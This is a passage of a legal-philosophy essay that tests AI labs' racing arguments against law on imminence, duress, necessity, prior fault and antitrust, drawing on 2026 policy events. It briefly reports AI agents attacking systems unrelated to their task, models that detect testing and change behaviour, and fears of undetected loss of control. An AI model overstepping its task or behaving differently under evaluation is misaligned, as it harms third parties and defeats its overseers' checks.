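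If that is right, imminence matters only as evidence that nothing milder would work. A distant danger usually leaves time to call the police or get out of the way, but once we know that nothing milder would work, the closeness of the danger adds nothing. Allhoff (2019) takes this view of self-defence in *Self-Defense Without Imminence*. He asks why the law should forbid force that is, by hypothesis, the only way a person could protect himself, and concludes that necessity should override imminence. By his count, only a handful of American states agree. Force can also be unnecessary when a danger is imminent. Allhoff describes a Florida taxi driver who shot a drunken passenger advancing on him with a knife, although he could have driven away.

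The Model Penal Code takes a middle position, in which the response has to be urgent even if the harm is some way off. Its rule on self-defence requires that force be "immediately necessary" against an attack "on the present occasion". For example, if an attacker turns to go and fetch reinforcements, his victim may disable him before he leaves, even though no one will strike a blow until he returns.

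Allhoff assumes that force is the only way to avoid the harm. In a real case someone has to show this, which is harder the further off the harm is. Robinson's crew can look at the leak and work out how far they are from shore, but a lab that fears a rival's future system has to guess how fast the danger is growing and when it will be too late to respond.

### A Friday threat and a Sunday crime

Duress laws differ on how close a threat must be. New York's duress statute covers only the use of force or its "threatened imminent use", while the Model Penal Code leaves out the word "imminent".

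The Supreme Court of New Jersey's *State v. Toscano* (1977) shows how much that word can matter. Joseph Toscano was the chiropractor who said he had falsified a medical claim out of fear of a gangster. One Friday evening William Leonardo, who ran an insurance fraud, phoned him for the third time to demand a false report. Leonardo reminded Toscano that he and his wife left his office by a dark entrance, and said they would "jump at shadows". Toscano thought about calling the police but hoped the trouble would go away, and on Sunday he handed over the report. The trial judge refused to let the jury consider duress, because the common law required a "present, imminent and impending" danger and Toscano had had time to get help. The jury convicted him, and the judge fined him $500.

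The higher court ordered a new trial. It reasoned that the police can't always prevent a harm that someone threatens to inflict later, and it quoted the Code's drafters on how "long and wasting pressure" can break a person down more effectively than an immediate threat. Juries would now weigh immediacy alongside other factors, including the gravity of the threatened harm, the seriousness of the crime and the chances of escape. The court still excluded murder. It also worried that people would abuse such an open-ended test, so it made defendants prove their duress. (Jury instructions from New Jersey Courts now put the burden on prosecutors to disprove it.)

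This approach helps a lab on timing, because years of competition certainly wear a lab down. But it also lets a jury weigh the seriousness of the crime, and Toscano's false report was trivial compared with the risk a racing lab imposes.

### The sleeping abuser

People who want to relax the imminence rule usually have in mind a more sympathetic defendant, a woman who killed her violent partner while he was asleep. Courts have refused to let such women plead self-defence because a sleeping man is not about to attack. Ferzan explains in *Defending Imminence* (2004) why such a woman may have had no better option. She may have no money and no shelter nearby, the police cannot guard her at all hours, and trying to leave is often the most dangerous thing she can do.

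Robert Schopp, a legal theorist, argues that when a woman uses force against her abusive partner while he sleeps, the legal test should be whether she needed to use it then, with imminence treated only as a sign of that need. If he is sure to attack again, and she is too weak to stop him when he is awake, his sleep may be her last chance to defend herself.

Ferzan disagrees, holding that self-defence is a limited right to respond to aggression, not a general permission to put one's own survival first. An imminent attack shows that someone has become an aggressor. Until then he only might become one, and she thinks we may not kill people for that. The woman might still have an excuse, because she may have had no fair opportunity to do anything else. On Schopp's view a friend could rightly help her, but on Ferzan's view the friend probably could not.

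A rival that trains a powerful model has not attacked anyone, so it is not an aggressor in Ferzan's sense. Racing uses no force against the rival, so it falls outside her theory of force against aggressors and counts as an act of self-preference, which she separates from self-defence. A lab would therefore have to show that racing was the lesser evil, because the people it endangers have done nothing to threaten it.

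Schopp's view is more favorable to the lab, but the woman still has a much stronger case. Her evidence is years of beatings by a man she knows well, and perhaps several failed attempts to get help. This evidence takes the place of an imminent threat. She also uses force only against the man who beat her.

### The Danube dams

In international law, Article 25 of the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) allows a state to plead necessity only if breaking an obligation is the "only way" to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril". The breach must not seriously impair an essential interest of any state owed the obligation, or of the international community as a whole. A state also can't plead necessity if it helped cause the situation. No treaty forbids racing to build AI, so a government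 doesn't need Article 25 to race. The article is still a useful guide to how close a danger must be before a state may put its own safety ahead of what it owes to others.

The International Court of Justice applied an earlier draft of this rule in the Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros case of 1997. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube. In 1989 Hungary suspended and later abandoned much of its share of the work, pleading a "state of ecological necessity". Among other things, it feared that the dam at Nagymaros would damage the wells that supplied two-thirds of Budapest's water.

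The judges accepted that Hungary had an essential interest in its environment, but they rejected its plea. The "mere apprehension" of a possible peril was not enough. A peril far in the future could still count as imminent, but only if the state could establish that its coming was "certain and inevitable". Hungary could not establish this. A committee of its own Academy of Sciences had reported that a reliable forecast would need at least five years of measurements after the works at Gabčíkovo were finished. The dangers upstream also depended on how the power station would be run, which the two countries had not settled. Hungary could also have protected Budapest's water by adding gravel to the river below the dam or, at greater cost, by purifying the water.

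On this test, a racing state would have to show that a hostile superintelligence was coming, though not that it was close. It can't do that when there is deep uncertainty about whether anyone will build such a system and what they would do with it. Hungary's doubts could not justify halting a dam project until people understood its dangers, so it would be strange if similar doubts justified speeding up AI.

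We can reasonably ask for better evidence from a person who wants to escape a risk by imposing another one on her neighbours than from a person whose escape endangers nobody. A defender of racing could object that certainty is too much to ask when the possible harm is catastrophic. Most of us would rightly leave a building that had a one in five chance of collapsing, but we wouldn't endanger anybody by leaving.

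### Preemptive and preventive war

A state wages preemptive war when it strikes first to stop an attack that is about to happen, and preventive war when it strikes at a threat that may develop later. FindLaw's *How Would the Bush Administration's Claims of Self-Defense* illustrates the difference with two Israeli cases. In 1967 Egypt massed troops on Israel's border and threatened to destroy the country, which made an attack imminent. The Iraqi nuclear reactor that Israel bombed in 1981 was only a potential threat.

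The traditional standard for striking first requires a threat that is "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment of deliberation". Ferzan notes that lawyers dispute whether even such a threat justifies striking before an attack has begun. A lab that plans its training runs months ahead could not meet the traditional standard.

The philosopher Michael Walzer thought the standard was too narrow. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he allowed a first strike against an enemy that clearly intended to do harm and was actively preparing to do it, if waiting would greatly increase the risk. He thought Israel's strike in 1967 qualified. But he rejected wars fought only to preserve a balance of power, because power is always shifting and states that went to war whenever it shifted against them would rarely be at peace.

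David Luban, a legal philosopher, argued in 2004 that the probability of an attack matters more than how soon it would come. He would allow preventive war in rare cases, against a state that had a record of aggression and was acquiring the means for more. He opposed a general right to preventive war, because every arms build-up would then give a rival grounds to attack.

After the attacks of September 2001, the United States claimed something close to a general right to strike first. Its 2002 security strategy proposed to "adapt the concept of imminent threat" to enemies who might use weapons of mass destruction without warning, and the country invaded Iraq the following year. Ferzan compares the argument for the invasion with a battered woman's argument for self-defence, since both rest on the claim that harm is inevitable and that no one should have to wait for it. *While Dangers Gather*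 makes the comparison in the other direction, using the American doctrine to rethink self-defence for battered women. The comparison makes the American government's case look stronger than it was, because the woman had already experienced the violence she feared, whereas the government was relying on inferences about weapons that it never found.

A country that races because a rival might pull ahead is acting on a motive that Walzer rejected as a justification for preventive war. Racing isn't war, so a defender of racing could reasonably ask for a lower standard. How much lower depends on how dangerous the racers think their systems are, and several of them think those systems could kill everyone.

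### Whether the last chance is closing

On a strict reading of imminence, a system that does not yet exist is not an imminent threat. A rival's existing models could be one, because someone could use them for an attack tomorrow. That is a reason to build defences against those models, but it supports faster training only if the defences require it.

On the looser reading, a threat is close enough if waiting would close the last chance to respond. This reading also requires racers to wait for as long as they safely can. Suppose a country is nine months ahead and would need a three-month lead to respond if its rival sped up. It can let the rival gain six months before it has to act. A country with the kind of lead that Anthropic describes would therefore struggle to claim that its last chance is closing. Rendall and colleagues also note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its export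 controls on advanced chips and has allowed Nvidia's H200 to go to China under certain conditions. A government would be unlikely to allow such exports to its rival if it believed its last chance to respond was closing.

The best reply is that a threat from self-improving AI may come without warning. Suppose that once a lab's systems can do its research, the first new generation takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The leader finishes its first four generations at 6, 9, 10.5 and 11.25 months. A rival that starts three months later finishes its first at nine months and its second at twelve. At nine months the leader is one generation ahead, which may not look alarming. Just over two months later it is three ahead and its lead is growing. The rival could have prevented this only by moving faster before there was much sign of a threat.

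Nobody knows whether progress would speed up like this, but it is plausible. Rendall and colleagues think we may already be seeing the early stages, because coding agents now do so much AI engineering. They also report reasons for doubt. New ideas still have to get through procurement and production, and the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent even from superintelligence. If he is right, a country that fell behind in AI could still defend itself.

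The reply would permit almost any preventive act. If a decisive lead can develop unseen, a lack of evidence that a rival has one is not reassuring, and every rival with enough chips becomes a present threat. The same reasoning would support bombing the rival's data centres, which might stop it more reliably than trying to stay ahead of it. It would also support a Chinese attack on American data centres, perhaps more strongly, since the Americans are ahead. A defender of racing can say that bombing is much worse than training a model, but the severity of the response has no bearing on how close the threat is.

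The reply could also be made at any time. In 2017 Musk said that companies had to race, and whatever opportunity he was worried about missing was evidently still open in 2026. This doesn't prove that it isn't closing now, because a warning that came too early can still be right later. But a developer who wants to be believed needs evidence that would not have been there all along. Evidence that a rival had handed most of its research to AI systems, and was assembling the computing power to run them at scale, would be much more persuasive than pointing out that it might be doing so in secret.

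### The developer's own system

A lab that counts a rival's future system as an imminent threat has to count its own future system as one too, since it knows far more about its own next model, including when it plans to start training. Courts have applied the imminence requirement strictly to protesters. In *State v. Warshow*, the court denied a necessity defence to opponents of nuclear power because the defence did not cover "speculative and uncertain dangers".

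The argument about invisible leads applies to loss of control too. Rendall and colleagues point out that frontier systems can often detect that they are being tested and sometimes change their behavior as a result, and that experts disagree about whether anyone would notice a misaligned system before it took control. A lab could therefore lose control irreversibly before it noticed anything wrong, just as it could fall irreversibly behind a rival without noticing. If the lab wins the race, as it hopes to, the danger from its own system will also arrive before the danger from a rival's.

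## Other ways out, and the duty to seek coordination

Courts care how close a threat is largely because a distant one leaves time to look for a way out. Someone who pleads duress or necessity also loses the defence if she had a safe avenue of escape, meaning a lawful and reasonable alternative to what she did. For a racing lab, the most attractive alternative is an agreement under which its rivals slow down too. Labs can no longer say that nobody is offering such an agreement, because the head of one lab publicly asked for it in September 2026.

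### How good an alternative has to be

In *R v Hudson and Taylor* (1971), two teenage girls falsely told a court that they could not identify a man accused of wounding. A group of men had threatened to cut one of them up if she identified him, and one of the men was watching from the public gallery. The prosecution said that the girls should have asked the police for protection. The English Court of Appeal quashed their convictions for perjury. The men could not have carried out the threat until the girls were back on the streets that night, but the court thought this made it no less frightening. It said juries should consider whether going to the police was a realistic option for someone of the defendant's age and circumstances.

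The House of Lords later thought this too generous. In *R v Hasan* (2005), Lord Bingham could not accept that a witness in court has no way to avoid giving in to a threat that nobody can carry out there. A defendant who doesn't expect the harm to follow almost immediately can usually go to the police instead.

North American courts apply the same rule to necessity. In *United States v. Bailey* (1980), four men who had escaped from a jail in Washington, D.C., said they were fleeing beatings, threats and fires. The US Supreme Court held that duress and necessity both fail if the defendant had a reasonable, legal alternative. Even a prisoner who had no such alternative must try to give himself up once the pressure lifts, and these men had stayed free for at least a month. In *Perka v The Queen* (1984), smugglers carrying marijuana from Colombia towards Alaska landed in Canada and said that engine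 trouble and bad weather had forced them ashore. The Supreme Court of Canada accepted that smugglers could plead necessity, but it upheld an order for a new trial because the judge had not told the jury to consider whether the smugglers had a legal way out.

An alternative can be very unpleasant and still count as reasonable. In *R v Latimer* (2001), a farmer had killed his severely disabled daughter, who was in constant pain. The Supreme Court of Canada held that he could have gone on caring for her and easing her pain as much as possible.

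An alternative can also be unlikely to succeed, and courts have differed on whether it still defeats a necessity defence. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), protesters who had disrupted a tax office in Arizona said they wanted to stop American involvement in El Salvador. A federal appeals court rejected their defence because they could have lobbied Congress, and it considered the mere possibility of Congress changing its mind enough. As a moral rule this is too strict, since it would defeat almost any plea about a harm that a legislature could prevent. A California court took a more practical view in *People v. Lovercamp* (1974), where two women had escaped from custody to avoid sexual assault. It held that prisoners need not complain to the authorities before escaping if a history of futile complaints shows that another would achieve nothing.

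These cases suggest that a person may reject an alternative if it would leave her in much the same danger, or if the burden on her would be far greater than the wrong it would avoid. The worse the wrong, the more she has to put up with. A hiker need not walk all night through a blizzard to spare a stranger's firewood, but she would have to if the only other way to keep warm were to set fire to an occupied house. A lab that would otherwise expose everyone to a risk of catastrophe should therefore accept even very burdensome alternatives.

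A lab should also make some attempts at coordination that will probably fail. In the earlier example of a careful lab racing a careless one, the danger was 18% if hurry raised both their risks by a fifth. An agreement that only removed the hurry would lower it to 15%. Even if asking for the agreement delayed the careful lab enough to add 0.3 percentage points of danger, it would be worthwhile if the chance of success were more than one in ten. Most ways of asking cause no delay.

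### What a lab could do instead

A lab has several alternatives to racing, and some of them don't depend on anyone else.

| Alternative | What it costs the lab | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down alone | Customers, investors and perhaps its place at the frontier | Nothing |
| Promise to slow down if others do | Very little until others accept | Matching promises and a way to check them |
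| Accept outside evaluators | Some secrecy, staff time and embarrassment | Competent evaluators |
| Ask for binding law | Political goodwill, then the cost of complying | A legislature willing to act |
| Ask the competition authorities to approve an agreement | Legal fees and delay | An answer |
| Merge with a rival or assist it | Independence and much of its future profit | A willing rival, and probably regulators |
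| Leave the field | The whole business | Nothing |

David Sacks, who shaped much of the Trump administration's AI policy, thinks a worried lab need only slow down on its own. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) quotes him as writing that labs frightened by their unreleased models should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He is right that nobody would stop them, but a lab that slows down alone reduces only its own share of the danger, and Anthropic objects that it may also let a less careful lab take the lead.

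A conditional promise is meant to avoid this. In mid-2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. As Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Anthropic thought a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced labs in more than one country, each able to confirm that the others had stopped. The labs would also have to agree on what would trigger the pause, what would end it and who would decide.

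Those details matter because conditional promises can fail even when everyone keeps them. If two labs each promise to stop once the other has stopped, both can race forever without breaking their word. They need a common trigger, such as a date or a test result, and someone they both trust to announce it. A conditional promise also requires nothing of a lab until somebody accepts it, so a lab that expects its rivals to refuse can make one without meaning it.

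OpenAI's charter makes an older and more generous promise: if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most human work) before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, points out that the charter doesn't define a safety-conscious project or specify how close to AGI the project must be. This leaves OpenAI to judge whether a competitor qualifies, and a lab that races because it thinks its rivals are careless will seldom decide that one does.

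Leaving the field ends a lab's own contribution to the danger, but other labs may fill some of the gap. A lab can reasonably treat leaving as a last resort, but it still has to explain why the milder options in the table weren't enough.

### What happened when a lab asked

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei called for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. He was persuaded because AI had been speeding up its own development since about that summer, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, in what became known as the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. Amodei thought that delaying critically capable models by a year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if labs spent the extra time on alignment.

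His plan had three steps. First, each frontier lab would give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so the evaluators could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to doing this regardless of what other labs did. Second, frontier companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law would otherwise prevent it. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify compliance.

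Garekar reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly backed the call, and that Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement. Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief confirmed the next day that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

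The administration refused. President Trump called the warnings "a hoax" and said that whoever won AI would win. But later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit, he agreed to hold a dialogue on AI with China and set up the channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the channel to a nuclear hotline. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the next round would be in November. Neither the dialogue nor the channel, as announced, limits how fast either country builds AI.

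On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses his preferred term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
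2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who tests the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord created no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

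Chinese experts rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown. They had little reason to welcome it, since he wanted the United States to negotiate with China while keeping its lead and its controls on chip exports.

In November Amodei tried again with an outline for a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. By then evaluators had begun working inside Anthropic. The law would also set a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own development, and control the pace of frontier development more generally. Amodei opposed any federal law that would stop states from going further in most areas, and he thought companies should remain liable for harm they carelessly cause even if they comply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Amodei answered the worry about China by arguing that there were other ways to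 restrain it, and that the American advantage was large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

This record makes it hard to argue that labs had no alternative. Amodei's main rivals endorsed the idea within days, and some turned out to be cooperating already. Bessent said on 8 September that China wouldn't pause, but by the end of the month the two governments had agreed to talk. None of this required a remarkable invention, so labs and governments could presumably have started sooner.

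However, the accord they reached so quickly does not require a slowdown. Companies can satisfy all four of its layers while training models as fast as they like, and an incident channel is mostly useful after something has gone wrong. Amodei won over his rivals but still could not obtain a binding limit, because that required a government that had refused and another country he had no power to bring in. A lab can truthfully claim that it cannot secure a general slowdown alone. That is a much narrower claim than having no choice, because a lab can give evaluators access, share what it learns about safety and delay its own models whether or not anyone else agrees.

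Governments have a weaker excuse than labs do. In June 2026 the US administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models for a couple of weeks, so it evidently can hold a lab back. It can also propose a mutual slowdown to China, which no company can do. Until it does so on terms China might accept, it has little basis for saying China would refuse.

### Which agreements antitrust law forbids

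In his essay, Amodei asked for a narrow waiver from antitrust law, which limits what competitors may agree to do. If that law forbids labs from agreeing to slow down, a joint slowdown is not a lawful alternative, and courts would not fault the labs for failing to pursue one.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification, and these ordinarily include agreements between competitors to limit output. An agreement between AI companies not to develop or release new models looks very much like an agreement to limit output.

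The legal risk depends on how labs arrange the pause. Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which labs test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses and notifies the other labs, which stop work on similar models until the danger is under control. If each lab decides for itself whether to stop, there is little legal risk, because there is no agreement. If each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the scheme is easier to defend than a formal agreement among the labs, although one lab's failed test still holds back another's products. A formal agreement carries the most legal risk. The features that would make a pause effective, such as firm commitments and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence that competitors have made an agreement.

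Labs also cannot count on safety as a defense for agreements that restrict competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that competitive bidding would lead engineers to do dangerous work. It held that a defendant cannot justify such a restriction by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had unlawfully agreed to slow down. Stan reports that the plaintiffs built their case almost entirely on public statements, treating Amodei's essay as the offer and the response to it as the acceptance. They also cited Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies understood the legal risk.

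Officials have been skeptical of the labs' request for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that, in his personal view, people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, as Godoy (2026) reports in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The administration described the request as digging a moat, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

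Antitrust law still leaves labs a good deal of room to coordinate. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, tested each other's publicly released models in 2025. Labs may generally lobby together for legislation, even legislation that would reduce competition, and obeying a law that required them to stop at certain thresholds would not be conspiracy. They can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which tells a company how the department views a proposed arrangement. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the competition experts consulted resisted a formal exemption, but many thought official guidance would help. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs have more room than the dispute over a waiver suggests.

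Antitrust law is therefore a real obstacle mainly to a binding agreement to hold back models. Even then, a lab can ask for clearance, which the oil companies in *Socony-Vacuum* failed to obtain before they acted.

Even if the authorities never answer, it would be strange for a lab that pleads necessity for racing to reject a joint pause for fear of damages, including the triple damages that antitrust law allows. If breaking a rule is ever the lesser evil here, agreeing to restrict output in breach of antitrust law is a much better candidate than racing. Altman's decision not to wait for an exemption fits this reasoning, whatever his motives were.

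One can object that cartels have always claimed to serve the public, and that a court would probably reject the plea. That is a good reason for labs to keep any such pause short, public and limited to the most dangerous work, but it doesn't make racing the better choice.

### Signs of a sincere search

Asking for coordination takes little effort, so even a lab that intends to race anyway has good reason to ask. Outsiders can't observe its leaders' intentions, but they can look at whether the lab sought coordination early, publicly and verifiably, whether it gave something up to do so, and whether it kept trying after a refusal.

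Agreements take a long time to prepare, so a lab that first proposes one when its next model is nearly ready gives its rivals little chance to accept. Anthropic's record on timing is mixed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei was asking for mandatory testing in June, three months before he called for a slowdown. He also argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about alignment from the weaker models of the time. He may be right about pausing then, but labs could have used those years to work out how to verify a pause and get legal advice on it. By Anthropic's own account, no institution yet has the authority and skill to decide when a model is too dangerous to build.

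Making the search public lets rivals and voters hold a lab to its word. It also creates legal risk, since the plaintiffs are now using the labs' public statements against them.

How much a lab is giving up is harder to judge. In an August post reproduced by The Code, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down leading companies and give smaller ones an advantage. His example was a California law that exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. This partly answers Ferguson's fear that regulation would keep newcomers out. But a proposed law burdens a lab only if it passes, so a sacrifice the lab has already made is better evidence. The evaluators inside Anthropic count as such evidence, and so does its decision on 30 November to pause the general release of new advanced models. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei was not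 worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Altman said that OpenAI would postpone its sale until it could make "confident safety decisions", though Basu notes that the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

Embedded evaluators would make a lab's claims easier to verify. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties, and that evaluators have no similar backing. This is a fair criticism of evaluators as a substitute for law. But to test a lab's sincerity, the power to publish findings without the lab's permission matters more than the power to punish it.

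How long a lab must keep asking depends on whether the answer might change. The prisoners in *Lovercamp* could stop complaining once they had good reason to think nobody would listen. A lab can't draw that conclusion from one refusal, because governments change their minds after elections, accidents and negotiations with other countries. Trump dismissed the slowdown in mid-September and was signing AI safety agreements before the end of the month, so Amodei had reason to return to the subject in November.

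As well as continuing to seek coordination, a lab must accept any offer from its rivals to slow down on terms it can verify, even if it is winning by then. The escaped prisoners in *Bailey* likewise had to give themselves up as soon as the pressure on them lifted, even though they would no doubt have preferred to stay free.

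## Predicaments the developers helped to create

A lab may have helped start the race even if it is now looking hard for a way out. Lawyers use the term "prior fault" for blameworthy conduct that helped create the predicament a defendant now pleads. Several frontier labs exist largely because their founders distrusted an earlier lab, and each new lab gave the others another rival to fear. Whether this counts against the labs depends on what their founders could have foreseen and whether the labs are asking for an excuse or a justification.

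### Rules on self-made danger

Aytach Hasan worked as a driver and minder for a woman who ran an escort agency in London. In 1999 she became involved with Frank Sullivan, who had a reputation as a violent drug dealer. By Hasan's account, Sullivan boasted to him of several murders, then ambushed him outside his home and told him to rob a client's safe or his family would be harmed. A jury rejected Hasan's plea of duress. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction, but the House of Lords restored it in *R v Hasan (Aytach)* (2005), where it also criticised the leniency shown to the two girls in *Hudson and Taylor*.

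E-Law Resources' *R v Hasan [2005] 2 WLR 709 House of Lords* quotes Lord Bingham's rule that someone who "becomes or remains associated" with criminals, when he ought to know that they may pressure him, can't plead duress if they do. He need not have foreseen which crime they would demand. According to E-Law Resources' *The Defence of Duress in Criminal Law*, a court in Northern Ireland applied the same idea to a man who had joined a terrorist organisation, and English courts have applied it to people who ran up debts with drug dealers.

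The Model Penal Code distinguishes between recklessness (knowingly running a serious risk) and negligence (failing to notice a risk one should have noticed). According to *Understanding Criminal Law* (2022), the Code treats a reckless person more harshly if they plead duress than if they plead necessity. The *German Criminal Code* also treats excuses and justifications differently.

| Defence | What counts as prior fault | What the person loses |
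|---|---|---|
| Duress, Model Penal Code | Recklessly entering a situation where coercion was probable | The whole defence |
| Duress, Model Penal Code | Negligently entering such a situation | The defence to offences that require only negligence |
| Necessity, Model Penal Code | Recklessly or negligently bringing about the emergency | The defence to offences for which that degree of fault is enough |
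| Duress, *R v Hasan* | Joining or staying with criminals despite foreseeable pressure | The whole defence |
| Excuse, German section 35 | Causing the danger, where one could therefore be expected to accept it | The excuse, though a judge may reduce the sentence |
| Justification, German section 34 | The text mentions none | Nothing |

The Code's leniency about necessity would do little for a lab, because it protects people accused of doing harm on purpose, and the labs are accused of recklessly imposing a risk. A lab that recklessly helped to start the race would therefore lose both necessity and duress as defences. Necessity might be even easier to lose in Hawaii. The official commentary in the Hawaii State Legislature's *§703-302 Choice of evils* suggests that, because of a change the legislators made elsewhere, negligently causing the emergency may be enough to remove the defence to any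 offence.

The rules on duress don't fit a lab exactly, since no rival has threatened its founders with violence. New Law Journal's *R v Ali* (2008) summarises a ruling that defendants lose the defence by exposing themselves to duress only if they could have foreseen threats of violence, whatever the occupation of the person making them. A founder could therefore say that she only exposed herself to competition. That is true, but the absence of violent threats also made her plea of duress weak to begin with. If we extend the excuse to cover commercial pressure, we should extend its exceptions as well.

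### The fire and the field

Paul Robinson, who devised the example of the leaking ship, thinks most of these rules focus on the wrong moment. In *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense* (1985), he describes a camper whose defective muffler starts a forest fire that threatens a town. The only way to stop the fire is to burn a neighbour's field as a firebreak. Colorado's statute at the time allowed a plea of lesser evils only if the emergency had arisen "through no conduct of the actor". Read literally, it made the camper guilty of arson for saving the town, even if he could not have known the muffler was defective.

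Robinson thinks this is a mistake even when the camper is at fault. Once the fire is spreading, everyone should want somebody to burn the field. If the law forbids the camper to do it, he has less reason to save the town, and a farmer who cares more about his crop than about the townspeople may lawfully stop him. A passer-by who helped the camper burn the field would be acting lawfully, while he would be committing a crime by doing the same thing.

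Under Robinson's proposal, burning the field is justified whoever does it, and the camper is held liable separately for starting the fire. His liability depends on his state of mind when he started it. If he wanted a reason to destroy an enemy's farm, he is guilty of intentionally burning the field. If he knew only that someone might have to burn it, he is guilty of burning it recklessly. If he couldn't reasonably have known, he isn't liable for the field. He still has a strong reason to burn it, because he may also be liable for the town if he lets it burn.

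Robinson treats excuses the same way. A man who pays a hypnotist to make him kill his wife is not responsible for what he does in the trance, but he is guilty of murder because he arranged the killing beforehand.

The law professor Larry Alexander agrees that the earlier and later acts need separate judgments. In *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense* (2021), he sees no deep puzzle, since a person can be to blame at one time and blameless later. He thinks the Model Penal Code comes close to getting this right. Robinson is more critical of the Code, partly because its rule on necessity mentions only recklessness and negligence. Read literally, the rule lets someone who started the fire on purpose keep a defence that a careless camper might lose.

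Christopher (2017), in *Exculpation as Inculpation*, reports that criminal law usually bars a defence that the defendant contrived, whereas most theorists, like Robinson, would allow the defence and punish the contriving. The courts' approach is more practical because nobody has to prove what a person foresaw years earlier. Robinson admits that proof is a difficulty for his proposal. It would be less difficult than usual for the AI labs, because lawsuits between OpenAI's founders made their emails public.

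### One lab in answer to another

Demis Hassabis and others founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested "a Manhattan Project for AI". Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation. The Tech Emails Files lists Altman's message among the documents from *Musk v. Altman*.

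OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015. DeepMind's success was probably one of the main reasons for OpenAI's founding, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*. In 2021 a group of OpenAI staff left to start Anthropic. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, started xAI in 2023 and presented it as an alternative to both OpenAI and Google.

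Altman's message contains most of the appeal to rivals in a few lines, and he wrote it before he had a lab to defend or a competitor pressing him. He was choosing whether to enter a race, and he could have stayed at Y Combinator without losing anything. His message is a justification that depends on the claim that AI was unstoppable. But in a June 2015 message included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he proposed holding back a letter on regulation, one of the milder ways of testing that claim, until the new lab was under way.

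### What the founders could foresee

Under *Hasan*, it is enough that a person should have foreseen the pressure. Robinson requires more, because someone can knowingly enter a coercive situation without any idea of what it will lead him to do. In his example, a man puts himself in kidnappers' power to help a relative they are holding hostage. He expects threats but doesn't intend to commit the robbery they later force on him. For an AI lab, it would be enough under *Hasan* that the founders should have foreseen competition, while Robinson's test would require that they foresaw it might lead them to build AI faster than they thought safe.

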